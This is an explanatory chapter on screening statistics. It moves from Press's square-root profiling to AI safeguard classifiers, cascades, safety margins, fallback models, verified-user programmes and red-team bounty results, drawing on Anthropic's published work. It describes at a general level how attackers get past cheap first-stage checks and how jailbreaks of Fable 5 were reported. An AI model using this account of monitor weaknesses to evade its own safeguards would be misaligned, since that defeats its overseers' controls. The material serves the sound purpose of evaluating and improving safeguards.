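Screeners who select people at random must still decide how often to select those who seem more dangerous. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) showed that, under certain assumptions, searching people in proportion to their risk is no better than ignoring the risk entirely. Under proportional selection, somebody with nine times the average risk gets nine times as many searches.

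Suppose one person in a population of N is a terrorist, and person i is that terrorist with probability pᵢ. Each search selects somebody at random, choosing person i with probability qᵢ, whether or not anyone has searched that person before. If i is the terrorist, the average number of searches until someone finds them is 1/qᵢ. Averaging over everyone who might be the terrorist gives

expected number of searches = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N

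If searches are proportional to risk, every term is 1 and the sum is N. If everyone is equally likely to be searched, each qᵢ is 1/N, and the sum is again N. Moving a little search probability from one person to another can lower the sum until pᵢ/qᵢ² is the same for everyone, so the sum is smallest when each qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. As Scientific American's *Face Value* explained, a traveller with nine times the average risk should get three times as many screenings.

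For example, 1,000 people pass through a checkpoint every day, and staff can search 100 of them. One of the travellers is a terrorist. A higher-risk group has 100 members, each nine times as likely to be the terrorist as any of the other 900, so the chance that the terrorist belongs to this group is one-half.

| How staff choose | Daily chance of a search, higher-risk person | Daily chance of a search, other person | Average days until the terrorist is caught | Chance of catching the terrorist on the first day |
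|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| By the square root of risk | 25% | 8.3% | 8 | 17% |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 5.6% | 10 | 28% |
| Only the higher-risk group | 100% | 0% | 1 or never | 50% |

Searching people in proportion to their risk wastes effort on repeat searches of the same innocent people. Before staff find the terrorist, they search each innocent member of the higher-risk group about five times on average, compared with twice under the square-root rule.

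The rule depends on staff not remembering whom they have already cleared. If they could keep a list and search each person once, starting with the highest risk, they would need about 300 searches on average instead of 800. Press accepts that such a search is more efficient, but it would require an authority that could list the whole population and search it in order. The rule also assumes that a search always recognises the terrorist. *Sqrt-biased sampling*, a post on the blog Graduate Descent, shows that if a search succeeds only with probability sᵢ, searches should be proportional to the square root of pᵢ/sᵢ, so people who are harder to recognise should be searched more often.

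The choice of goal matters even more. Press minimises the average number of searches needed to find the terrorist, which makes sense if the terrorist keeps returning without doing any harm. If the terrorist will attack on the first trip, the last column of the table applies, and it is best to concentrate searches on the highest-risk people. That advantage disappears if a terrorist group can probe the profile before choosing whom to send. If all searches are equally effective, the best policy against such a group is to search everyone at the same rate, because any other policy gives the group somebody to send who is less likely to be searched.

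The square-root rule also needs accurate risk estimates. Nobody has enough cases to estimate an individual traveller's risk of terrorism reliably, and using ethnicity or nationality instead puts the burden on innocent members of a group. In a later article, Press argued that racial profiling does no better than uniform random sampling, according to UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010). The mathematics supports this for searches in proportion to risk, but milder profiling could still help if the estimates are right. The case against racial profiling therefore also has to rest on the quality of the estimates and on fairness.

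Using risk estimates can reduce the burden on minorities. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* examined police frisks for weapons and found that officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. If officers had frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon, they could have found almost as many weapons while frisking far fewer people, including far fewer members of minorities. A frisk is a single chance to find a weapon, so it is closer to the last column of the table than to Press's repeated searches. But the estimate assumes that people who carry weapons would not learn to look less suspicious.

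## Safety margins, staged checks and graded responses in AI safeguards

Most of the screens described so far check each item once and then pass it or stop it. Companies that guard AI models can also check requests in stages, deliberately flag some that are probably harmless, answer flagged requests with a weaker model, and apply looser rules to customers they have verified. The trade-off between false positives and false negatives remains, but these measures can bring in new evidence, make an error less harmful, or separate groups with different base rates.

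### Two checks in sequence

A cascade runs every item through a first check that uses few resources and sends only the flagged items to a second check that uses more. If the operator in the million-item example sets the first check's threshold at 1, that check flags 98 of the 100 harmful items and 158,639 benign ones. The second check is equally accurate, uses an independent measurement and has a threshold of 2, so it flags 84% of the harmful items it receives and 2.3% of the benign ones. Because the measurements are independent, the rates multiply, and the cascade detects 0.977 × 0.841, or 82%, of harmful items, with a false positive rate of 0.159 × 0.0228, or 0.36%. A single check with the same detection rate would need a threshold of 2.08 and would flag 1.9% of benign items.

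The second check examines only 16% of the items. If the first check costs 1 unit per item and the second costs 10, the cascade costs an average of 2.6 units per item, compared with 11 for running both checks on everything.

Requiring an item to exceed both thresholds still wastes information. An item that scores 5 on the first check and 1.9 on the second is not flagged, although the two scores together are strong evidence of harm. An item that scores 1.1 and 2.1 is much less suspicious, yet the cascade flags it. The operator can avoid this by adding the two scores of each item that reaches the second check and flagging the item if the sum is high enough.

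| Screen | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged | Items given the costly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 82 | 18,900 | none |
| Cascade, item must exceed both thresholds | 82 | 3,600 | 16% |
| Cascade, scores added at the second check | 82 | 470 | 16% |
| Both checks on every item, scores added | 82 | 450 | 100% |

Adding the scores gives the operator nearly all the accuracy of running both checks on everything, for about a quarter of the price.

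These figures assume that the two checks make errors independently. If the second check used the same score as the first, the cascade would flag the same items as a single check at a threshold of 2, so it would save money but be no more accurate. If the two scores instead have a correlation of 0.5 within each class, a cascade that flags only items exceeding both thresholds detects 83% of harmful items with a false positive rate of 1.3%, compared with 2.1% for a single check that detects as many. The cascade therefore cuts false positives by about a third, compared with about four-fifths when the checks are independent.

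An evader needs to fool only one of the checks. If evaders can make their items look entirely benign to the first check, only 16% of those items reach the second. The cascade then catches 13% of all the evaders' items, whereas the second check alone would have caught 84%. A cheap first check therefore also needs to be hard to fool.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described how Anthropic trained classifiers to guard its models against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what is permitted and forbidden. A language model wrote examples of both, and the classifiers learned from them. One classifier read the user's input, and another read the model's output as it appeared. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier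 scored how likely the complete response was to be harmful, and the system stopped the response if the score passed a threshold.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for a later version, which covered only chemical weapons, by what amounts to the Neyman-Pearson rule. They maximised detection on a set of jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards) while capping false positives on public data. One cap limited the rise in false positives to half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million real exchanges with ChatGPT.

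The guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With a broader constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method gave a false positive rate of about 1.74%, so the false positive rate depends heavily on how broad the forbidden subject is.

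In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the system's separate request and response classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the response together with the request, because some harmful exchanges look innocent when each part is checked alone. The new classifier resisted attacks better but needed about 50% more computing than the old pair.

To reduce compute, they tried a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The smaller one, which used about a third as much compute as the larger, screened all traffic and passed on about 10%. They set the larger classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations on its own, and set the smaller one's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but only part of this came from the cascade, because a more efficient large classifier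 accounted for a factor of three by itself. The smaller classifier used about 77% of the remaining compute because it screened all traffic.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which requires almost no extra computation. An AI model computes thousands of intermediate numbers for each token as it writes a response, and the probe's score is a weighted sum of these numbers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

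Because one flag stops the whole response, a probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained it on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word would not be enough. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

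This is the cascade with added scores from the table above. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it act on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe sent it.

The probe and the separate classifier also complement each other. On a set of attack attempts, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks. Cunningham and colleagues chose each combination's weights using the same attacks on which they measured success, which inflates the result, although equal weights did almost as well. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did, so scientists' requests are more likely to need the second stage to clear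 them.

The published refusal rates need some care. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which makes the improvement look almost eightfold. But the 0.38% was a rise in refusals per conversation, on a small sample, for a system that covered chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged. Cunningham and colleagues also give figures that are closer to like for like:

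| System | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

On this comparison, refusals fell by about a third from the first system to the last, though the last refuses slightly more than the two before it. The larger gains were in cost and in resistance to Anthropic's hired attackers. The systems guarded different models at different times, so even these rates are not perfectly comparable. The rates also include correct refusals, so each is an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly refused. All the figures come from Anthropic's own researchers.

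### Sorting by topic first

OpenAI's monitors for biology also have two tiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who draw on OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. A second monitor, which uses more compute, then examines only the content flagged as biology-related. Anthropic's probe in the weapons system looked for jailbreak attempts instead.

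A topic is usually easier to recognise than a harmful purpose, so a classifier that uses little compute can find most of the relevant requests. An evader has to disguise the whole subject to get past it. But the second tier must then check every request on the topic, including students' homework questions, and this workload becomes large for a popular subject.

By September 2026, Anthropic was using a similar first stage for cybersecurity. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a probe escalates any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity. The probe's result and a separate classifier then determine whether the traffic is blocked.

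However the first tier sorts requests, the system catches a harmful one only if both tiers recognise it. If the first tier recognises 95% of harmful requests and the second recognises 90% of those it sees, the system catches 85.5%. The detection rate (or "recall") of either tier alone therefore overstates the protection, unless the other tier misses nothing.

Safeguards can also check traffic after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and its most capable related models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. Such a check can use evidence that no single request contains, but it reduces honest customers' privacy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists data retention among the subjects of customer feedback. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported plans for a system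 that would keep the data in storage the customer controls.

### Flagging harmless requests on purpose

A safety margin is a band of probably benign items that the operator flags on purpose. Suppose the operator in the million-item example most wants to stop items that score above 2, and sets the threshold at 1. The margin between 1 and 2 adds 135,891 false positives, but an evader who starts above 2 must now lower the score by more than one point to get through. A smaller reduction works only for items that started in the margin, and nearly all of those are harmless.

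According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, and expected the extra false positives to frustrate users. Its reasoning is that a minor jailbreak gets only into this margin, while more serious ones unlock a particular harmful behaviour or a whole class of them.

The margin protects against small changes in score, but an attacker may find a way to change a request that lowers its score by more than the margin, or a harmful request that scores low from the start. No one can determine the necessary width from the classifier in advance, because it depends on techniques that attackers have yet to find.

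When it restored the model in July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block, in four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, developing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
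| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, incident response | Allow, though the margin catches some |

The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". That definition excludes some blocked requests that are benign and would ordinarily count as false positives, such as those from a penetration tester whom a company has hired to attack its own systems. Anthropic can therefore change its false positive rate by changing what it intends to block.

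### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and reported that its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified fallbacks to the weaker model, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to honest users. It is also measured per session, and one session may contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, a 5% session rate would correspond to flags on about 0.26% of requests.

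The false positive rate can also be much higher than average among people who work in security. CSO reported that routine incident response, detection and forensic tasks from Rob T. Lee, of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, were diverted to the weaker model. The Context (2026), relaying an interview with TechCrunch, reported that Matt Suiche, a security specialist at a start-up, found that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger a switch. Both men were doing work that Anthropic lists as benign. Two early testers are too few to establish a rate, but a very wide margin produces false positives of this kind.

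Suiche thought that the classifier responded to keywords. Anthropic describes it as a trained AI system, and an earlier study of older models found that attack vocabulary explained few of their refusals, so the classifier may have responded to similarity in meaning instead. The Context also objected that the company's classifier now decides what counts as security work. Other specialists worried about the opposite error, with some warning that the guardrails might not be sufficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*.

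On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

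Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. By this account, the attack reached only the safety margin. Anthropic had a strong incentive to reach that conclusion, but anyone with access to the other models could repeat the comparison.

The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

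The 99% figure applies to one known technique. An attacker who knows that this technique no longer works will try another, which the figure doesn't cover. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. The trade-off may still have been rational for the company, because after 12 June it could lose every user for weeks over a bypass that did little harm in itself. Under the Bayes rule, a miss with worse consequences justifies a lower threshold, whether those consequences come from attackers or from the government.

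A scale for the severity of jailbreaks might make such reactions more proportionate. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's published draft rates a technique by how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it requires, and how easy it is to discover. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools gets an overall rating of zero.

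The draft applies the scale to Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have rated as severe, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A miss therefore does less harm as other tools become able to find the same flaws, and an operator who never revisits the threshold will eventually block requests that no longer give an attacker any advantage.

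### Better classifiers or narrower rules

Anthropic later announced two large reductions in unwanted flags. An operator can achieve such a reduction in several ways. Suppose the operator in the example starts with a threshold of 2 and cuts false positives by 85%, from 22,748 to about 3,400. Raising the threshold to 2.7 would do this, but the classifier would then catch 62 harmful items instead of 84. A better classifier, which gave harmful items a mean score of 3.7, could use the 2.7 threshold and still catch 84. The operator could also permit some kinds of item that were previously forbidden and stop flagging them, without making the classifier any better at telling harmful items from benign ones. Distinguishing these cases requires the detection rate before and after the change, measured against the same definition of harm.

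On 7 August, Anthropic reported that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85% in its own testing. At launch, the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, with advice from internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now usually get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

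Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes benign queries from dual-use ones. Some of it must also come from changed rules, since the launch version blocked ordinary biology questions by design. The 85% reduction covers fallbacks of every kind, so it isn't strictly a reduction in false positives, though the distinction doesn't matter to someone who wants to understand a blood test. Virologists have gained very little, because the new classifier still generally flags dual-use research as well as harmful research. Anthropic checked that it does, but gave no detection rate.

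When Fable 5.1 was released in September, ITPro reported Anthropic's claim of a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives. The system card confirms that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5, a less restricted model. The comparison with the launch leaves out the July classifier, which flagged more routine coding.

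Two other changes affect the claim. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which narrows what the classifiers forbid and would reduce the number of flags even if they were no more accurate. Anthropic also widened the safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks, and a wider margin adds false positives. A 60% reduction despite the wider margin suggests that the classifiers improved, but we cannot tell from a single percentage how much of the reduction came from that improvement and how much from the narrower rules. Both this figure and the 85% are Anthropic's own.

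### Answering with a weaker model

When a classifier flags an exchange with Fable 5, a less capable model usually answers instead. This fallback model was Opus 4.8 at launch, and by August Opus 5 had replaced it for biology. The user gets some help instead of none, so a false positive does less harm.

Suppose that in the million-item example a miss carries a loss of 10,000 units, refusing an honest user a loss of 1 unit, and giving that user a weaker answer a loss of 0.1 units. Under the Bayes rule, replacing refusals with weaker answers lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 0.73.

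| Response to a flag | Threshold | Harmful items missed | Benign items flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.5 | 7 | 66,801 | 134,000 |
| Weaker model | 1.5 | 7 | 66,801 | 73,500 |
| Weaker model | 0.73 | 1 | 232,000 | 35,000 |

Fallback reduces the total harm from errors by about three-quarters, even though it more than triples the number of honest people flagged. A company that introduces fallback therefore has a reason to widen its safety margin too, and Anthropic did both with Fable 5.

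The table assumes that flagged harmful items do no damage, which is true when the system refuses them. When it falls back to a weaker model instead, an attacker still gets whatever help that model will give. Anthropic reports in the Fable 5.1 system card that its classifiers fired consistently on all the cyber capability tests, so the model performed nearly identically to Opus 4.8, and concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8. If so, the fallback limits the additional harm from releasing the new model, but attackers can still get the help that Opus 4.8 already gave them.

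The effect of a flag depends on the gap in ability between the two models. Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so a fallback on that task would have made little difference to an honest programmer or an attacker. On a problem that only the stronger model can solve, the fallback stops an attacker but is almost as bad as a refusal for a legitimate researcher. The average loss can be a tenth of a unit even when a few users lose the whole unit.

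### Verified professionals and trusted travellers

Operators can also divide users into groups and screen each group differently, if they can tell which group a user belongs to. In the June suspension, the order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not identify them and had to shut out Americans too.

Anthropic now runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and biology professionals. Its Cyber Verification Program gives vetted defenders reduced safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that access to the Mythos models would follow. The biology programme, which Anthropic is developing with the US government, has enrolled its first participants. Fable still blocks professional biology for everyone else.

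Verification helps because it separates groups with different base rates. Suppose verified professionals account for 100,000 of the million items but only one of the 100 harmful ones. If the loss from a miss is 10,000 times the loss from a false positive, the Bayes rule gives a threshold of 2.27 for the professionals and 1.47 for everyone else. The professionals' false positive rate falls from 6.7% to 1.2%. The operator's total loss falls by only 3%, because most items come from unverified people, who face a slightly stricter screen than before.

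The benefit to real professionals is probably larger, because a common threshold flags their harmless requests more often than the average user's.

A looser screen also attracts people who want to exploit it. In the example, a harmful item has a 6% chance of getting past the general screen and a 23% chance of getting past the one for verified users. If 20 of the 100 harmful items came from verified accounts, the base rate among those accounts would be more than twice the rate among everyone else. The operator should then screen verified users more strictly, even though the programme was meant to give them a looser screen. The looser threshold makes sense only while verified accounts' share of harmful items is smaller than their share of all items.

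The vetting therefore has to keep attackers out, even when several members of a group each apply. If each of five members has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. Attackers may also steal or buy the account of someone who qualified honestly, so a check at enrolment is not enough alone.

Airports face the same problem with trusted-traveller lanes. In the United States, TSA PreCheck gives a lighter inspection to members who have passed a background check. In the Carnival Booth model, an airport that thoroughly searches a random 8% of passengers catches 29% of attackers. If it moves 40% of passengers into a trusted lane with only the basic check, it can thoroughly search 13% of the others. It then catches 32% of attackers in the regular lane but only 25% of those in the trusted lane.

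| Share of attackers in the trusted lane | Attackers caught |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7% |
| 20% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 29.0% |
| All | 25.0% |

The trusted lane improves security only if fewer than 40% of attackers use it, since 40% of ordinary passengers do. A terrorist group that has members with clean records can choose one of them for the attack, so the background check has to detect more than a criminal past. Keeping some random searches in the lane reduces what such a member gains by using it, but leaves fewer searches for elsewhere.

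AI companies can also limit what an impostor gains by relaxing only the safeguards that would interfere with a user's professional work. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved biologists but keep the cybersecurity ones in place, so an impostor who got into that programme would get no extra help with a cyberattack.

Some of Anthropic's customers can use its most capable model without being able to instruct it directly. Claude Security, a product for business customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's own code, list flaws and suggest repairs, which a person must approve. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access because the user cannot ask the model to write an exploit. The restriction gives honest users less flexibility, but it also removes most of the model's value to an attacker who gains access. The list of flaws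 could still help an attacker who submitted somebody else's code, so the operator has to check who owns the code as well as who is asking.

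## Measuring error rates when the adversary adapts

An operator can count a screen's false positives because somebody reviews the flagged items, or because people complain when the screen wrongly stops them. Most false negatives prompt neither a review nor a complaint. In the million-item example, a threshold of 2 flags 22,832 items, and reviewers who check 1,000 of them at random will find about four harmful ones. The operator can estimate the false positive rate without checking any items, because it is almost the same as the share of all items flagged, here 2.28%. The 16 harmful items that the classifier misses are among the 977,168 it passes, which normally nobody examines.

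### Auditing the items that passed

A random audit of 10,000 unflagged items would find 0.16 harmful ones on average, so about 85% of such audits would find none. Reviewers would have to check about 61,000 items for each miss they found. If they wrongly judged one benign item in 1,000 to be harmful, they would report about ten misses in the 10,000-item audit, and probably none of them would be real.

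An audit that finds nothing still sets a limit. If a share p of the unflagged items is harmful, the probability that n random checks find none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. With 95% confidence, therefore,

p ≤ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the earlier limit of one armed subway rider in 900. For an audit of 10,000 items, the limit is 0.03%, or up to 293 harmful items among the 977,168. Since the classifier flagged 84 harmful items, its detection rate could be from 22% to 100%.

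Checking items just below the threshold is more efficient. In the example, about nine harmful items and 44,000 benign ones score between 1.5 and 2, so an audit of 10,000 items from that band would find two harmful ones on average. This works well against evaders who lower their scores only as far as necessary. It can't find harmful items that scored like ordinary traffic, and those may be the misses the operator most needs to know about.

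Examining an item may not show whether it is harmful, either. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, note that reliable labels for malware and network attacks are typically unavailable. Researchers often use services such as VirusTotal instead, whose verdicts are not always consistent. Arp and colleagues warn against removing the uncertain cases from the test data. A detector tested only on clear cases will look better than it is.

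### No failures on yesterday's attacks

Because audits reveal so little, most estimates of the detection rate come from test items known to be harmful. The rule of three applies to these tests too, so if a classifier catches all of 3,000 test attacks, its miss rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence, for attacks drawn at random from the same population.

Adversaries do not choose their attacks at random. Suppose someone finds a technique that gets past the classifier half the time, and a fifth of attackers adopt it. The miss rate then rises to at least 10%, a hundred times the limit, even though the testers made no mistake. A larger test set would have helped only if it had included the new technique.

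The rule can mislead even when nobody invents a new attack. If one existing attack in 10,000 works, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of including no working attacks, but attackers who find one that works will all use it.

Some tests overstate how well detectors perform because they ignore when samples appeared. Arp and colleagues describe malware studies that mixed old and new samples, so the detectors learned from programs that appeared after some of those in the test. A detector in use can't learn from future malware, so testing it only on samples newer than its training data gives a fairer estimate, although future attackers may also react to the detector itself.

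### An easy benchmark and a harder one

A fixed test set can also hide the effect of the threshold. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) screened requests to a small language model with Jev, a decision model that gives each request a score between 0 and 1. They tested it on 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection, and on 200 harmful and 250 safe prompts from the XSTest collection. Many of XSTest's safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to choke an opponent in judo.

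| Threshold | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered | Harmful XSTest prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 67.1% | 89.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.765 | 0.8% | 14.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 7.5% | 10.8% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 reduces the number of safe prompts refused from 27 to 10. It also nearly doubles the number of harmful XSTest prompts answered, from 15 to 29, but the system answers only two more of the 520 harmful AdvBench prompts. An operator who tested misses only on AdvBench would therefore see little reason not to raise the threshold. Jev gives AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so few of them score near either threshold, while the harmful XSTest prompts average 0.87.

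Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tested a tiered screen, which passes prompts with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and checks the model's answers to the rest. It refused 4.0% of safe prompts and answered 5.6% of harmful ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the simple screen refused 10.8% and answered 2.4%, so neither was better on both errors. But when the simple screen also refuses 4.0% of safe prompts, it answers only 4.6% of harmful ones, so it beats the tiered screen.

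Adjusting the tiered screen's thresholds as well lowered its figure to 3.9%, but Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose those thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure the result. In a separate trial, they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The two designs then did equally well. Both refused 14% of the safe prompts, although the thresholds had kept refusals to 10% on the tuning prompts. The test had about 100 safe prompts, so chance could explain the increase. Still, tuning a threshold on test data tends to make a screen look better than it is, and Arp and colleagues list it among ten common mistakes.

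The labels were also imperfect, because a program counted a prompt as answered unless the response was empty, matched a list of refusal phrases, or was blocked by Jev. One of the researchers read 40 answers that the unscreened model had given to harmful prompts and found that six were harmless. The answer rates in the table therefore probably overstate how often the model gave harmful help.

### Test sets with too many attacks

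Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers published over ten years at leading security conferences for ten mistakes, and found at least three in every paper. One mistake is choosing a performance measure that doesn't account for how rare attacks are. They illustrate it with artificial data containing one attack for every 100 benign items. The ROC curve looks excellent, but the precision is too low for many security uses. The curve doesn't show this problem because it plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, and neither depends on the base rate.

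Almost three-quarters of the prompts in the Jev study were harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, 703 of the 730 prompts that got no answer were harmful, a precision of 96%. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the precision would be below 1%. It should be higher than that in real use, because ordinary requests rarely sound as dangerous as XSTest's safe prompts. Estimating it would require a sample of real traffic.

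### Red-team results as statistics

A fixed test uses the same prompts even after the screen blocks them. In adaptive testing, often called red-teaming, people who know about the screen keep altering their attacks until one works or they give up. Since 2025, adaptive testers have found ways past AI safeguards that had withstood earlier tests, including some with several stages.

In their 2026 paper on Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues describe paying outside testers up to $35,000 to get past four successive systems and obtain answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. A strategy counted as a serious failure if, on at least six questions, it produced answers that scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the counts.

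| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

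The intervals use the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare events occur when each of many independent attempts has the same small chance of success. Thirteen failures are compatible with a true average between 6.9 and 22.2. If the average were below 6.9, 13 or more failures would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above 22.2, 13 or fewer would occur less than 2.5% of the time. Dividing these limits by 695 gives the rates per thousand attempts.

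The newest system's failure rate is about a quarter of the oldest one's, but their intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference, so a direct comparison is better. The two systems had 14 failures between them, and the newest received 22% of the attempts. If both were equally hard to break, the newest would have at most one of the 14 failures about 15% of the time. The result therefore favours the newest system, but it isn't strong evidence. One failure in 695,000 attempts would have been much more convincing, because chance alone would produce that result only about 0.1% of the time.

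Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the attempts were not independent trials. A tester may submit hundreds of variations on one idea, and one success can lead to several similar ones. The calculation also divides a number of strategies by a number of individual queries. If the 13 failures came from only four separate ideas, the interval should be based on a count of four, and its upper limit would be about nine times its lower limit instead of three times.

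The rules also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions, and stopped counting their attempts against a credit allowance. Without that limit, testers may have submitted more attempts per idea, which would lower the failure rate even if the screen were no stronger. Changing the questions can also affect the results a great deal. In the company's 2025 test, the hardest of ten questions was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Anthropic also raised the rewards for strategies that worked on every question and lowered them for other strategies, which may have changed what testers looked for.

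### Time to the first failure

An attacker needs only one way past a screen, so the time until somebody finds one may be a more useful measure than the failure rate. The single serious failure in Anthropic's newest system took 30 hours to find. In each of the other three systems, somebody found a serious failure faster.

Those 30 hours include only the successful tester's time. All the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system. One failure in that time is compatible with a rate anywhere from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. At the higher rate, ten people working full-time could expect to find a serious failure in less than a week.

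Results also depend on who does the testing. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions, for the cascade of two exchange classifiers. With 569,000 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one per 190,000 attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't give the number of attempts, so we can't tell whether the experts' success rate exceeded the limit. The bounty result describes what one group could do with the methods they used. The same caution applies to the newest system, for which participants again found no universal jailbreak.

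A robustness claim also needs to include the false positive rate. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that about 183 active testers had found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The prototype they tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later system, also with separate input and output classifiers, refused only 0.073%, and testers found four universal jailbreaks. The classifiers, questions and testers differed, so the refusal rate may not explain the whole change, but the earlier result was weak evidence about the robustness of a system that customers could use.

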